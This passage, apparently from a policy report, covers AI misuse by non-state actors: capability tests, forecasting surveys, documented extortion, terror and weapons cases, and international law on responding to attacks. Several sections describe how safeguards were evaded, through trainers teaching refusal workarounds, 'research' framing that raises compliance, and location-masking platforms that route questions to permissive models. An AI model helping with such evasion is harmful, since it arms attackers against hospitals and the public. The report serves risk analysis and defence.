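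The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained people. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give beginners enough skill or motivation to keep going. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and four in ten of those needed at least three further attempts to get an answer.

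If onboarding uplift is real, it would first increase the number of attackers rather than the number of catastrophes. That could still make a crisis harder to manage, because investigators looking for the source of a major blackout, for example, would have to sort through more intrusions by people who had nothing to do with it.

The trial measured people working with models from 2025. AISI also tests what models can do without human help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long an expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Mythos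 Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

A whole attack is harder than separate tasks because an early mistake can ruin it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two practice networks that AISI built to test whole attacks. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations and factories. Testers tried seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose steadily, without a plateau, as they allowed more computing power. A group with more money could therefore get a better attack from the same model by paying for more computing power.

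In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished the company attack in 3 of 10. These figures are already out of date, since Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own cyber tests.

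AISI cautions that its results do not show how models would fare against defended, real-world systems. Its test networks were small, and nobody was watching for intruders or shutting down accounts. The model also began with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI is now adding active defences to its tests. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that AI agents can get into at least some live systems, although the OpenAI agents involved had far more computing power than most gangs could afford.

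### Whether AI makes cyberattacks strategic

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Michael Sulmeyer (2026), a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, tries to explain why hackers have so rarely crippled a country. He writes that cyber weapons have almost always been tactical in practice, despite decades of talk about their strategic power. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, had to work within complicated secrecy rules and, above all, could not assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI agents will mainly relieve the shortage of experts, and so greatly expand what cyber operations can achieve.

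CNAS (2025) gives an idea of how severe that shortage was. Sophisticated attacks require months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which helps explain why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Four thousand hours, for example, is about two years of full-time work for one expert. A state can pay for that many times over, but a gang usually cannot. If AI agents can do most of the work, the gap between states and gangs narrows.

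Sulmeyer writes about tools of statecraft, but his argument may apply even more strongly to non-state actors. A criminal gang has no secrecy rules, so one of the three constraints never held it back. The difficulty of predicting effects is also a weaker restraint on people who don't care whom they hurt. That difficulty could make a catastrophe more likely, since a gang trying to extort one company might bring down a service that hospitals in several countries depend on. Governments would then face what looked like a strategic attack, though nobody had planned one.

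The strongest reply is that defenders get AI too. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to help defence more than offence, because it excels at detection but is weak at deception. Attackers must stay hidden during a long intrusion, and AISI's tests did not measure whether AI can do this because the networks were undefended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts. Participants also expected AI to help defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. They thought attackers had adopted AI only gradually, mainly because their old methods still worked.

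The meeting took place before the release of the models that completed AISI's simulated attacks, so its picture of attackers is out of date. The participants' view of defenders is less dated. They blamed the slow adoption of defensive AI more on costs, regulation and overworked staff than on technology. The balance between attack and defence will differ between organisations, and attackers can choose the weakest. A large bank can probably keep up, but a small water company or a rural hospital may not.

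### What forecasters expect

None of these tests gives the probability of a catastrophe, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical abilities. One of these, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

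AI may well have reached that ability already. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A team is harder to beat than an individual, but models have improved greatly since then.

The institute then ran a second survey, about the Active Site trial. Before anyone knew the trial's result, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would finish the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

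| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard they once found the basics. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

The same people estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so the answers overstate the risk from non-state attackers alone. The median estimate was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

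The two surveys support different estimates of the risk. An expert who relies on the troubleshooting test might now say 1.5% a year, while one who relies on the laboratory trial might say 0.2%. The newer evidence about bad advice from the 2025 models is a reason to put less weight on the lower figure. If these rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 2% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

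The respondents thought there were obstacles besides laboratory skill. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only to 0.7%. They also did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

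### Between a passed test and a catastrophe

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to produce such an estimate with a simple model that combines test results with historical cases and expert opinion. In one of its scenarios, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. With a rise of that size on the core tasks in the Active Site trial, about 17% of the AI group would have succeeded, which is just inside the confidence interval. So even the largest laboratory trial could not quite rule out an effect large enough to matter, though making the virus is only one part of an attack.

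The volunteers in these trials were paid and did not want to hurt anyone, so the trials cannot show how many people would try to kill thousands if they could, or whether AI would increase that number. If there are very few such people, even a large uplift adds little risk. The onboarding effect in the RAND trial hints that early success can keep people going, but finishing a puzzle for pay is poor evidence about people's willingness to commit murder.

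A group's ability to organise is just as hard to test. Active Site supplied a legal laboratory with all the equipment and materials, and each volunteer worked on separate tasks without combining them into one project. A real cell would have to obtain everything without arousing suspicion and keep its members loyal for months. AI might help with the planning, but each extra member could inform on the group.

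Luck matters more in real attacks than in trials, because trials measure average performance and a catastrophe may need only one success. As with attempts to start a catalytic war, the chance that at least one group succeeds can be substantial if many try, even when each is unlikely to. Bad luck can also make an attack fail, for example if the attacker contaminates a sample or picks the week when a security team is replacing its passwords.

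Real defences are the largest omission from these tests. Police, network engineers and suppliers who check their customers can stop an attack before it does harm, and doctors and emergency services can limit the harm afterwards.

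## What criminals, extremists and armed groups have done with AI so far

Real attackers face obstacles that controlled tests leave out, and by late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about how they fared. Chan lists seven ways AI could help non-state actors do harm, and wants the United States and China to share information about these actors. Such actors have already used AI in five of the seven ways, and a small team has attempted a sixth, an autonomous weapon. There seems to be no public case of a non-state group using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

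| Possible use | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Documented | Data theft and extortion in which AI agents did most of the work |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Documented, with little reach | An advertising firm's network of about 70 fake news sites |
| Phishing (messages or pages that trick people into giving up passwords) | Documented | Usually one step in a larger theft |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Projection | None by a non-state group |
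| Data collection and targeting | Documented | One activist's searchable database of political opponents |
| Attack planning | Documented | Boko Haram, and at least eleven plots in Europe and North America |
| Autonomous weapons | Attempt | A drone swarm that Russian freelancers tested in simulation |

"Documented" here means that someone used AI for the purpose. Whether the attack would have failed without AI is much harder to establish.

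### Break-ins and extortion

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to extort money from at least 17 organisations. The victims included hospitals, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. The criminal automated almost every stage. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude chose which data to steal and analysed the victims' finances to set each ransom.

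The demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Particle News' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*. These amounts don't measure the victims' losses. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a detector for similar behaviour and passed technical details to the authorities.

A year later the scale had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and claimed they could remotely control an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes.

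One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An attacker reached thousands of organisations through a different supplier. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find and worked with governments and victims to repair the damage.

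These results look better than those of the volunteers in the RAND trial, who rarely finished the harder attacks even with AI. Part of the difference is probably that the volunteers had to attack the network they were given, while a criminal can scan thousands of companies and attack one that has left a password exposed.

Security companies have also reported attacks in which AI did even more. In July 2026 Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported what it assessed to be the first extortion operation run from beginning to end by an AI agent. The agent entered through a server exposed to the internet, adapted as it went and attacked the victim's main database. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that no human was directing the agent.

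Somebody presumably still started the agent and hoped to collect the money. In the cases Anthropic investigated, people continued to choose the targets, review the results and decide how to profit from them. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack in November 2026 in which a person carried out some parts and an AI agent carried out others. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report, a human directed every step.

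The case with the most potential for wide harm may have been a planned attack that failed. Google found an attacker with a working exploit for a software flaw still unknown to the software's maker, and believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI. It was the first such case Google had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the plan early. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the full report from May, describes a broader shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use of AI.

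### Scams, false news and propaganda

Most criminals have used AI for more ordinary work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing methods faster and less error-prone. The company's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes romance scams. These crimes can ruin individual victims, but they don't create an emergency for a government.

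Anthropic traced one large disinformation network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network included about 70 invented news sites and more than 300 fake social media accounts, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Few real people seem to have read the articles, and Anthropic removed the account before the network built an audience.

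Terrorist groups use AI for propaganda too. Europol, the European Union's police agency, noted in its *TE-SAT 2025 Summary* (2025) that generative AI is being used to create and spread propaganda and hate speech. More recently, according to the World Border Security Congress, Europol has called AI a potential "force multiplier" and reported that terrorists are experimenting with synthetic audio and video. In a crisis between states, this propaganda matters mainly because a group that learns to fake a sermon could use the same skills to fake an order from a general.

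### Terrorists and lone attackers

Until recently, researchers thought that jihadist groups made limited use of AI. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described its use by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated, with video editing as one example. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, then held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions in northeast Nigeria, and their accounts differed from GNET's description.

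HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions had set up specialist AI units. These units held the accounts, paid for subscriptions and answered commanders' questions, while ordinary fighters generally had no access. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign trainers linked to Islamic State visited one faction, bringing laptops and teaching ways to get around safeguards. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. In an interview in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich called the practice institutionalised, meaning it could survive the death of any one expert.

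The former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better tactics. One said the group lost 60 of 200 fighters in an attack, then learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. If these accounts are true, the harm was real but conventional. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. The evidence also comes from the memories of 27 former members, some of whom may have exaggerated. ASIS International cites analysts and American officials who think AI is unlikely to transform terrorism overnight, because terrorist groups usually adopt technology cautiously.

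Broekaert and Clarke discuss Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that such groups tend to take up tools that are cheap, portable, easy to hide, simple to use and on sale to anyone. A chatbot on a phone fits that description, unlike a laboratory for growing viruses. The theory would therefore predict roughly what has happened, with AI helping people build bombs and plan raids long before it helps them start an epidemic.

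In Europe and North America the typical user is an individual or a very small group. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025. In August 2026, for example, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers once relied on "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who coached them over social media, and that some now use chatbots instead. Police used to be able to find a plot by watching the coach. They can't do that when the attacker uses a chatbot, although the company that runs it has a record of the exchange.

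That record helps only if someone acts on it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account linked to a person who carried out a mass shooting in Canada eight months later. The family of a badly injured girl is suing the company for not telling the police about the account's troubling activity, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On the family's version of events, OpenAI did nothing beyond banning the account. It is far from certain that a warning would have prevented the shooting.

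Some attackers who used AI have succeeded. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding came from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, whose *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts over 30 publicly known cases in which people got practical help from AI for terrorism, extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. AI didn't necessarily cause these deaths, since some of the attackers would surely have killed people anyway.

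The same organisation tested 27 models with almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers described an identical request as "research". Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These results fit the accounts from Nigeria, where trained users looked for ways around refusals.

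### Drones and guided weapons

There is little evidence that armed groups use AI to fly their drones. In April 2025 Islamic State West Africa Province, one of the two Boko Haram factions, attacked a military base in Borno, northeast Nigeria, with four drones carrying grenades. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* (2025) describes this as the group's first use of drones for a direct attack, after earlier use for surveillance, and does not suggest that the drones chose their own targets. However, former fighters recalled asking AI how to improve explosives that drones deliver, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*.

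The case on Chan's list closest to an autonomous weapon involved a small team of Russian freelancers. Starting in May 2026, they used Claude Code to build software for a swarm of exploding drones. The software included a small onboard language model that could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic, which discovered the project and banned the accounts, did not report that a swarm had flown.

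A cell in northern Yemen got further with a cruder weapon. It used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, and its plans included a guided rocket and a ballistic missile meant to travel more than 2,000 km. The cell test-fired the rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned them and shared what it knew with governments and companies. By then the cell had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude, so the ban could not undo all of its gains.

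### Where a state may be involved

Some of the most capable users of AI work for governments. Their operations are evidence about a different problem from misuse by non-state groups, because officials could contact the government responsible if an operation caused a crisis. Anthropic connects one espionage campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, and traces a set of programs for attacking air defences to Chinese military research institutions.

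Other cases are harder to classify as state or non-state. The Russian drone builders claimed to have money from their country's defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that they were not a state body. If the ministry funded them without directing them, they would still count as non-state actors in this report. The Yemeni cell worked in a region largely controlled by the Houthi movement, which runs a government there that most countries do not recognise. Anthropic did not name the organisation behind the cell.

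A group in the Chinese province of Hunan is the hardest to classify. It targeted about fifty organisations around the world, searched for unknown flaws in security products and collected material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. This looks like state espionage, and Anthropic describes it as an espionage operation. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job at a security company, and they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China.

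Investigators could once treat skill as a clue, because few gangs had it. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related bodies and broke into at least 14. The activist also used tens of millions of rows of stolen data to build a search engine for looking up political opponents by name. For a month, the whole campaign ran on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity at first appeared to be theirs.

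This weakens the argument that a sophisticated attack probably has a state behind it. Anthropic also had the advantage of seeing the attackers' instructions to the model, which officials investigating a blackout probably would not have.

### What the record leaves out

The evidence comes largely from companies, and each sees only its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages, so one company may see only part of a plan. Anthropic says that it cannot see what happens to influence operations' material after it is published. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to write malware or for similar work. That figure covers only the people Anthropic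 caught, and those it missed may have behaved differently.

The gap is even larger for open-weight models, because no company sees what people ask when they run them on their own computers. The public record therefore probably overstates, by an unknown amount, the share of misuse that involves the big commercial services.

Attackers' failures are also easier to find than their successes. Companies publish reports on operations they have disrupted, and police bring foiled plots to court. A gang that stole data unnoticed, or used AI only to write a convincing email, may never be reported. Deadly attacks are an exception because they draw investigators, though the attacker's chat history may still be lost or secret.

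Other pressures push the numbers up. Security firms sell protection and benefit from announcing the first attack of a new kind. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. A headline such as CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* is hard to interpret, because "linked" could cover anything from a ransom note polished with AI to an attack that AI agents ran alone. The individual cases are better evidence than any such total, although they establish only what is possible and not how common it is.

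### Qi's argument about combinations

In an essay in Chan's collection, Qi Haotian calls for attention to "contextual risk" as well as "capability risk". A deepfake does limited harm alone, but it can destabilise a fragile country as part of a coordinated campaign. AI tools for designing organisms become most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. Qi adds that developing countries may be especially exposed, because small groups can cause disproportionate disruption where police and regulators have few resources.

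The biological cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists, mostly with state support, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. In May 2026, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that hid its users' location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days and soon adapted the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

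The safeguards in that case only partly worked. They blocked the original request, and Anthropic found and closed the accounts. But the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner services that retained no data, and Claude helped edit later outputs of the research. Claude also wrote much of the code that sent the sensitive questions to other models, because the developer had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic had no control over the laboratory, the middlemen or the competing models. In a second case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get only mostly clerical help, and only from Anthropic's weakest models. But the researcher probably already had the virus samples, which a chatbot can't supply.

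Qi's view has practical appeal because a government can inspect laboratories even if it can't stop models from improving. But it is hard to test because almost any crime has several causes. It may also understate the importance of model capability, since a better model can replace some of the other ingredients. The French-speaking activist, who had no team, used AI agents to do a team's work.

Factors other than knowledge still seem to matter a great deal for mass killing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that knowledge has rarely been the only limit on terrorists. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and supplies risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately, and those willing to take that risk still need materials and organisation. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but their groups' use of AI stayed conventional.

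### How far the harm has gone

Tech Against Terrorism links AI to more than 70 deaths across more than 30 cases, the gravest harm on record. A single attack that killed that many people would be terrible, but the police and hospitals of most countries could handle it. The epidemic that forecasters considered, with 100,000 deaths, would be more than a thousand times as deadly.

Data theft has affected the most people, with tens of millions of passenger records exposed at a single airline. Victims may suffer fraud for years, but they don't need rescue. None of these cases exceeded what one country's ordinary emergency services could manage, and neither did the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

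The gap probably offers less protection against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. A group that wants to start an epidemic still has to make and release a pathogen. The ShinyHunters affiliates already had access to important companies, sometimes with full administrative control, and they used it to steal data because stolen data is worth money. Someone with the same access who wanted to cause destruction could have wiped the systems instead.

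## What international law and international bodies provide for

If someone used advanced AI to shut down hospitals in several countries, international law would give the governments involved many duties but little power over one another. A criminal group that did this would be breaking national law. International law mainly binds states, so it applies to such a group mostly through any state that sponsors it, the state it operates from and the states it harms.

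### When a state answers for a private group

The standard rules on state responsibility come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible for a private group's act if the group was following the state's instructions or acting under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the American embassy in Tehran because Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation after militant students seized the embassy.

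It is hard to prove that a state controls a non-state group. In 1986 the ICJ decided Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels. The court did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they happened. It held the United States responsible only for its own conduct, including its support for the rebels. A war crimes tribunal later proposed a looser test, overall control of an organised group, but the ICJ kept the stricter one in 2007.

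AI agents could make effective control even harder to prove. A government might give a gang a capable model and a general aim, then let AI agents choose the targets, so that no official controlled any particular attack. The government would probably have broken the law by helping, but it might not be legally responsible for the attack itself.

### The duty to prevent harm from one's own territory

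Victims may find it easier to make a case against a state that knew of the danger and did nothing. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

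Lawyers call this duty "due diligence." It requires a state to make a reasonable effort, even if that effort fails, once the state knows or should have known of the harm. A victim that knows where an attack comes from can invoke the duty without first proving who ordered it, which is useful when attribution is weak.

Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it does, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have doubted it. In 2015, a UN group of experts included a version of the duty among eleven norms for state behaviour, but those norms are voluntary, as interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity* notes. Another of the norms is that states should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack hits critical infrastructure abroad.

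The disagreement affects how a victim state may respond. If another state breaches a binding duty, the victim may take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. It may not take them if the other state has only ignored a voluntary norm. Nobody can take countermeasures against the gang itself, because the law of countermeasures covers only relations between states.

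Due diligence also does little to restrict the initial release of an open-weight model. No general rule of international law prohibits a state from letting a company publish one. After publication, the state could make every reasonable effort to recover the copies and still fail.

### Self-defence against a group

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but does not specify who the attacker must be. Before 2001, the usual view was that a private group's attack counted as an armed attack only if a state had sent the group or was substantially involved.

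The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council condemned them in a resolution that also recognised the right of self-defence. The United States then went to war in Afghanistan with wide support. The precedent for using force against a non-state actor is not clear-cut, because the United States also accused the Taliban government of sheltering al-Qaeda. In a 2004 opinion the ICJ described Article 51 in terms of an attack by one state on another, and in 2005 it left open whether large attacks by irregular forces could justify self-defence.

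States disagree most about what a victim may do on the territory of a state that did not order the attack. In 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it could strike Islamic State in Syria without Syria's permission, because the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group. Supporters of this "unwilling or unable" test argue that a country shouldn't have to endure attacks from land that nobody polices. Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, object that the UN Charter contains no such test. The test also lets the victim decide for itself whether the other state is unwilling or unable, and powerful states are the most likely to use it.

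An AI-run attack would make the "unwilling or unable" test even harder to apply. "Unable" used to suggest a government that had lost control of a province. But when AI agents can do serious damage within an hour, even a rich and cooperative state may be unable to stop them in time. If "unable" covered such a state, the test would permit force against almost any state where an attacker had rented data centres.

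Other conditions would usually rule out force. The harm must be grave enough to count as an armed attack, which the ICJ judges by its "scale and effects". Many governments accept that a cyberattack could qualify if it killed people as a bombing would, but the exact threshold is unsettled. Force must also be necessary and proportionate, so a state could not lawfully bomb a data centre if the local police could disconnect it. A state that is misled by a false flag and strikes the wrong country has probably broken the law, even if its mistake was sincere.

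### What the Security Council has ordered in advance

Two resolutions already bind every UN member. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted in September 2001, requires states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. States must also help with each other's investigations and take steps to prevent attacks, including by warning other states. If police in one country learned that a terrorist cell was about to attack hospitals in another, they would have to pass on a warning. But the resolution does not define terrorism, so a government could argue that the duty does not cover a gang that only wants a ransom.

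Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control related materials. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists, so a government can arguably extend the definition to some AI models by listing them. The resolution doesn't apply to a cyberattack on a hospital. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) reported that 157 states had named national points of contact for the resolution and that a comprehensive review was due in 2027. Those contacts deal mainly with laws and reports, so their number is a poor measure of how fast anyone would respond to an outbreak.

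Both resolutions aim to prevent and punish attacks, and neither names a body to direct the response to one. The Council could take that role during a crisis. It can give states binding orders under Chapter VII of the Charter, for example to disconnect particular servers or to admit investigators. That would make it the nearest thing to a worldwide lead authority. An order needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A veto would be likely if suspicion fell on one of those five or on a close ally.

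### Which body can act on which kind of harm

Below the Security Council, the kind of harm determines which international bodies can help. All of them depend on governments' cooperation, although a few can begin work without it.

| Body | What starts its work | What it can do | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) | A report of a disease event, from a government or another source | Declare an international emergency and recommend measures | Nobody's to declare an emergency, but the host's to work in a country |
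| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | A UN member's allegation that someone used chemical or biological weapons | Send experts to establish the facts | The host's, for access |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | A member's request for an investigation or help | Inspect, send help and in some cases name the attacker | Members accepted inspections when they joined, but teams still need cooperation |
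| INTERPOL | A request from a national police force | Circulate alerts, compare data and send support teams | The national police's, at each step |
| UN cyber contact directory | A message from one government to another | Connect diplomats and technicians | Both sides', since replies are voluntary |
| Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) | A warning from another team or a victim | Share evidence and fixes | The network owner's, unless national law gives the team more power |

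The WHO has the most developed procedure. Its International Health Regulations, with amendments that took effect in September 2025, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. The duty to share information applies "irrespective of origin or source", so officials cannot wait until they know whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them, and the government must begin doing so within 24 hours.

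If the Director-General and the affected government cannot agree within 48 hours that there is an emergency, the Director-General consults a committee of experts and then decides. The amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that spreads widely, overwhelms health systems and causes serious disruption. Neither declaration lets the WHO command anyone. The WHO says it recommends health measures and member states implement them. The regulations also exclude law enforcement and security measures from the definition of a health measure, so other bodies would have to search for the attacker.

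Coverage is also uneven. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments, seven because their parliaments had not yet approved them. The United States rejected them for political reasons and has also withdrawn from the WHO. It has more AI companies than any other country, yet it might be outside the organisation that coordinates the medical response during a deliberate epidemic.

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism could investigate whether an epidemic was an attack. It has no permanent inspectors, so UN officials would have to assemble a team from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, and then negotiate access. The mechanism can examine allegations against a non-state group, as in 2013, when Syria requested an investigation of an attack that it blamed on rebels. That team's task was to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had. The UN has never used the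 mechanism for a biological attack.

There is a stronger institution for responding to chemical attacks, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). When a member asks for help after an attack, the Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and aim to report within another 72, with extensions if necessary. The OPCW also keeps a team ready to assist after chemical attacks by non-state actors. It can sometimes identify the attacker. In 2024 it attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack in the Syrian town of Marea to Islamic State, though the finding came far too late to help manage the crisis. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation.

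INTERPOL passes messages between police forces in 196 countries around the clock, but its staff cannot arrest anyone. Its constitution bars it from political and military matters. Helping police find a ransomware gang fits its role well, but it may have to stop helping if a victim accuses a foreign government of directing the gang, even though investigators would still need the same evidence.

For cyberattacks, governments have focused on knowing whom to contact. In 2013 and 2015, expert groups recommended a list of contacts, according to *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The UN OEWG's *Letter from OEWG Chair* (2023) contains a draft design for a voluntary directory to which states could nominate diplomats, technicians or whole institutions. The directory opened in May 2024, and more than 120 countries have joined, according to UNIDIR's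 *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*.

Some members are not yet sure that the directory would work in a crisis. The transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* records their debate in July 2026. Argentina said that success depended on more than "ping tests", which check whether a contact answers, because states also needed the confidence to use the directory in a real incident. Vanuatu pointed out that the same few officials were often the contacts for the directory, a police network under the new UN cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and links between CERTs. It asked for guidance on which channel to use for which purpose.

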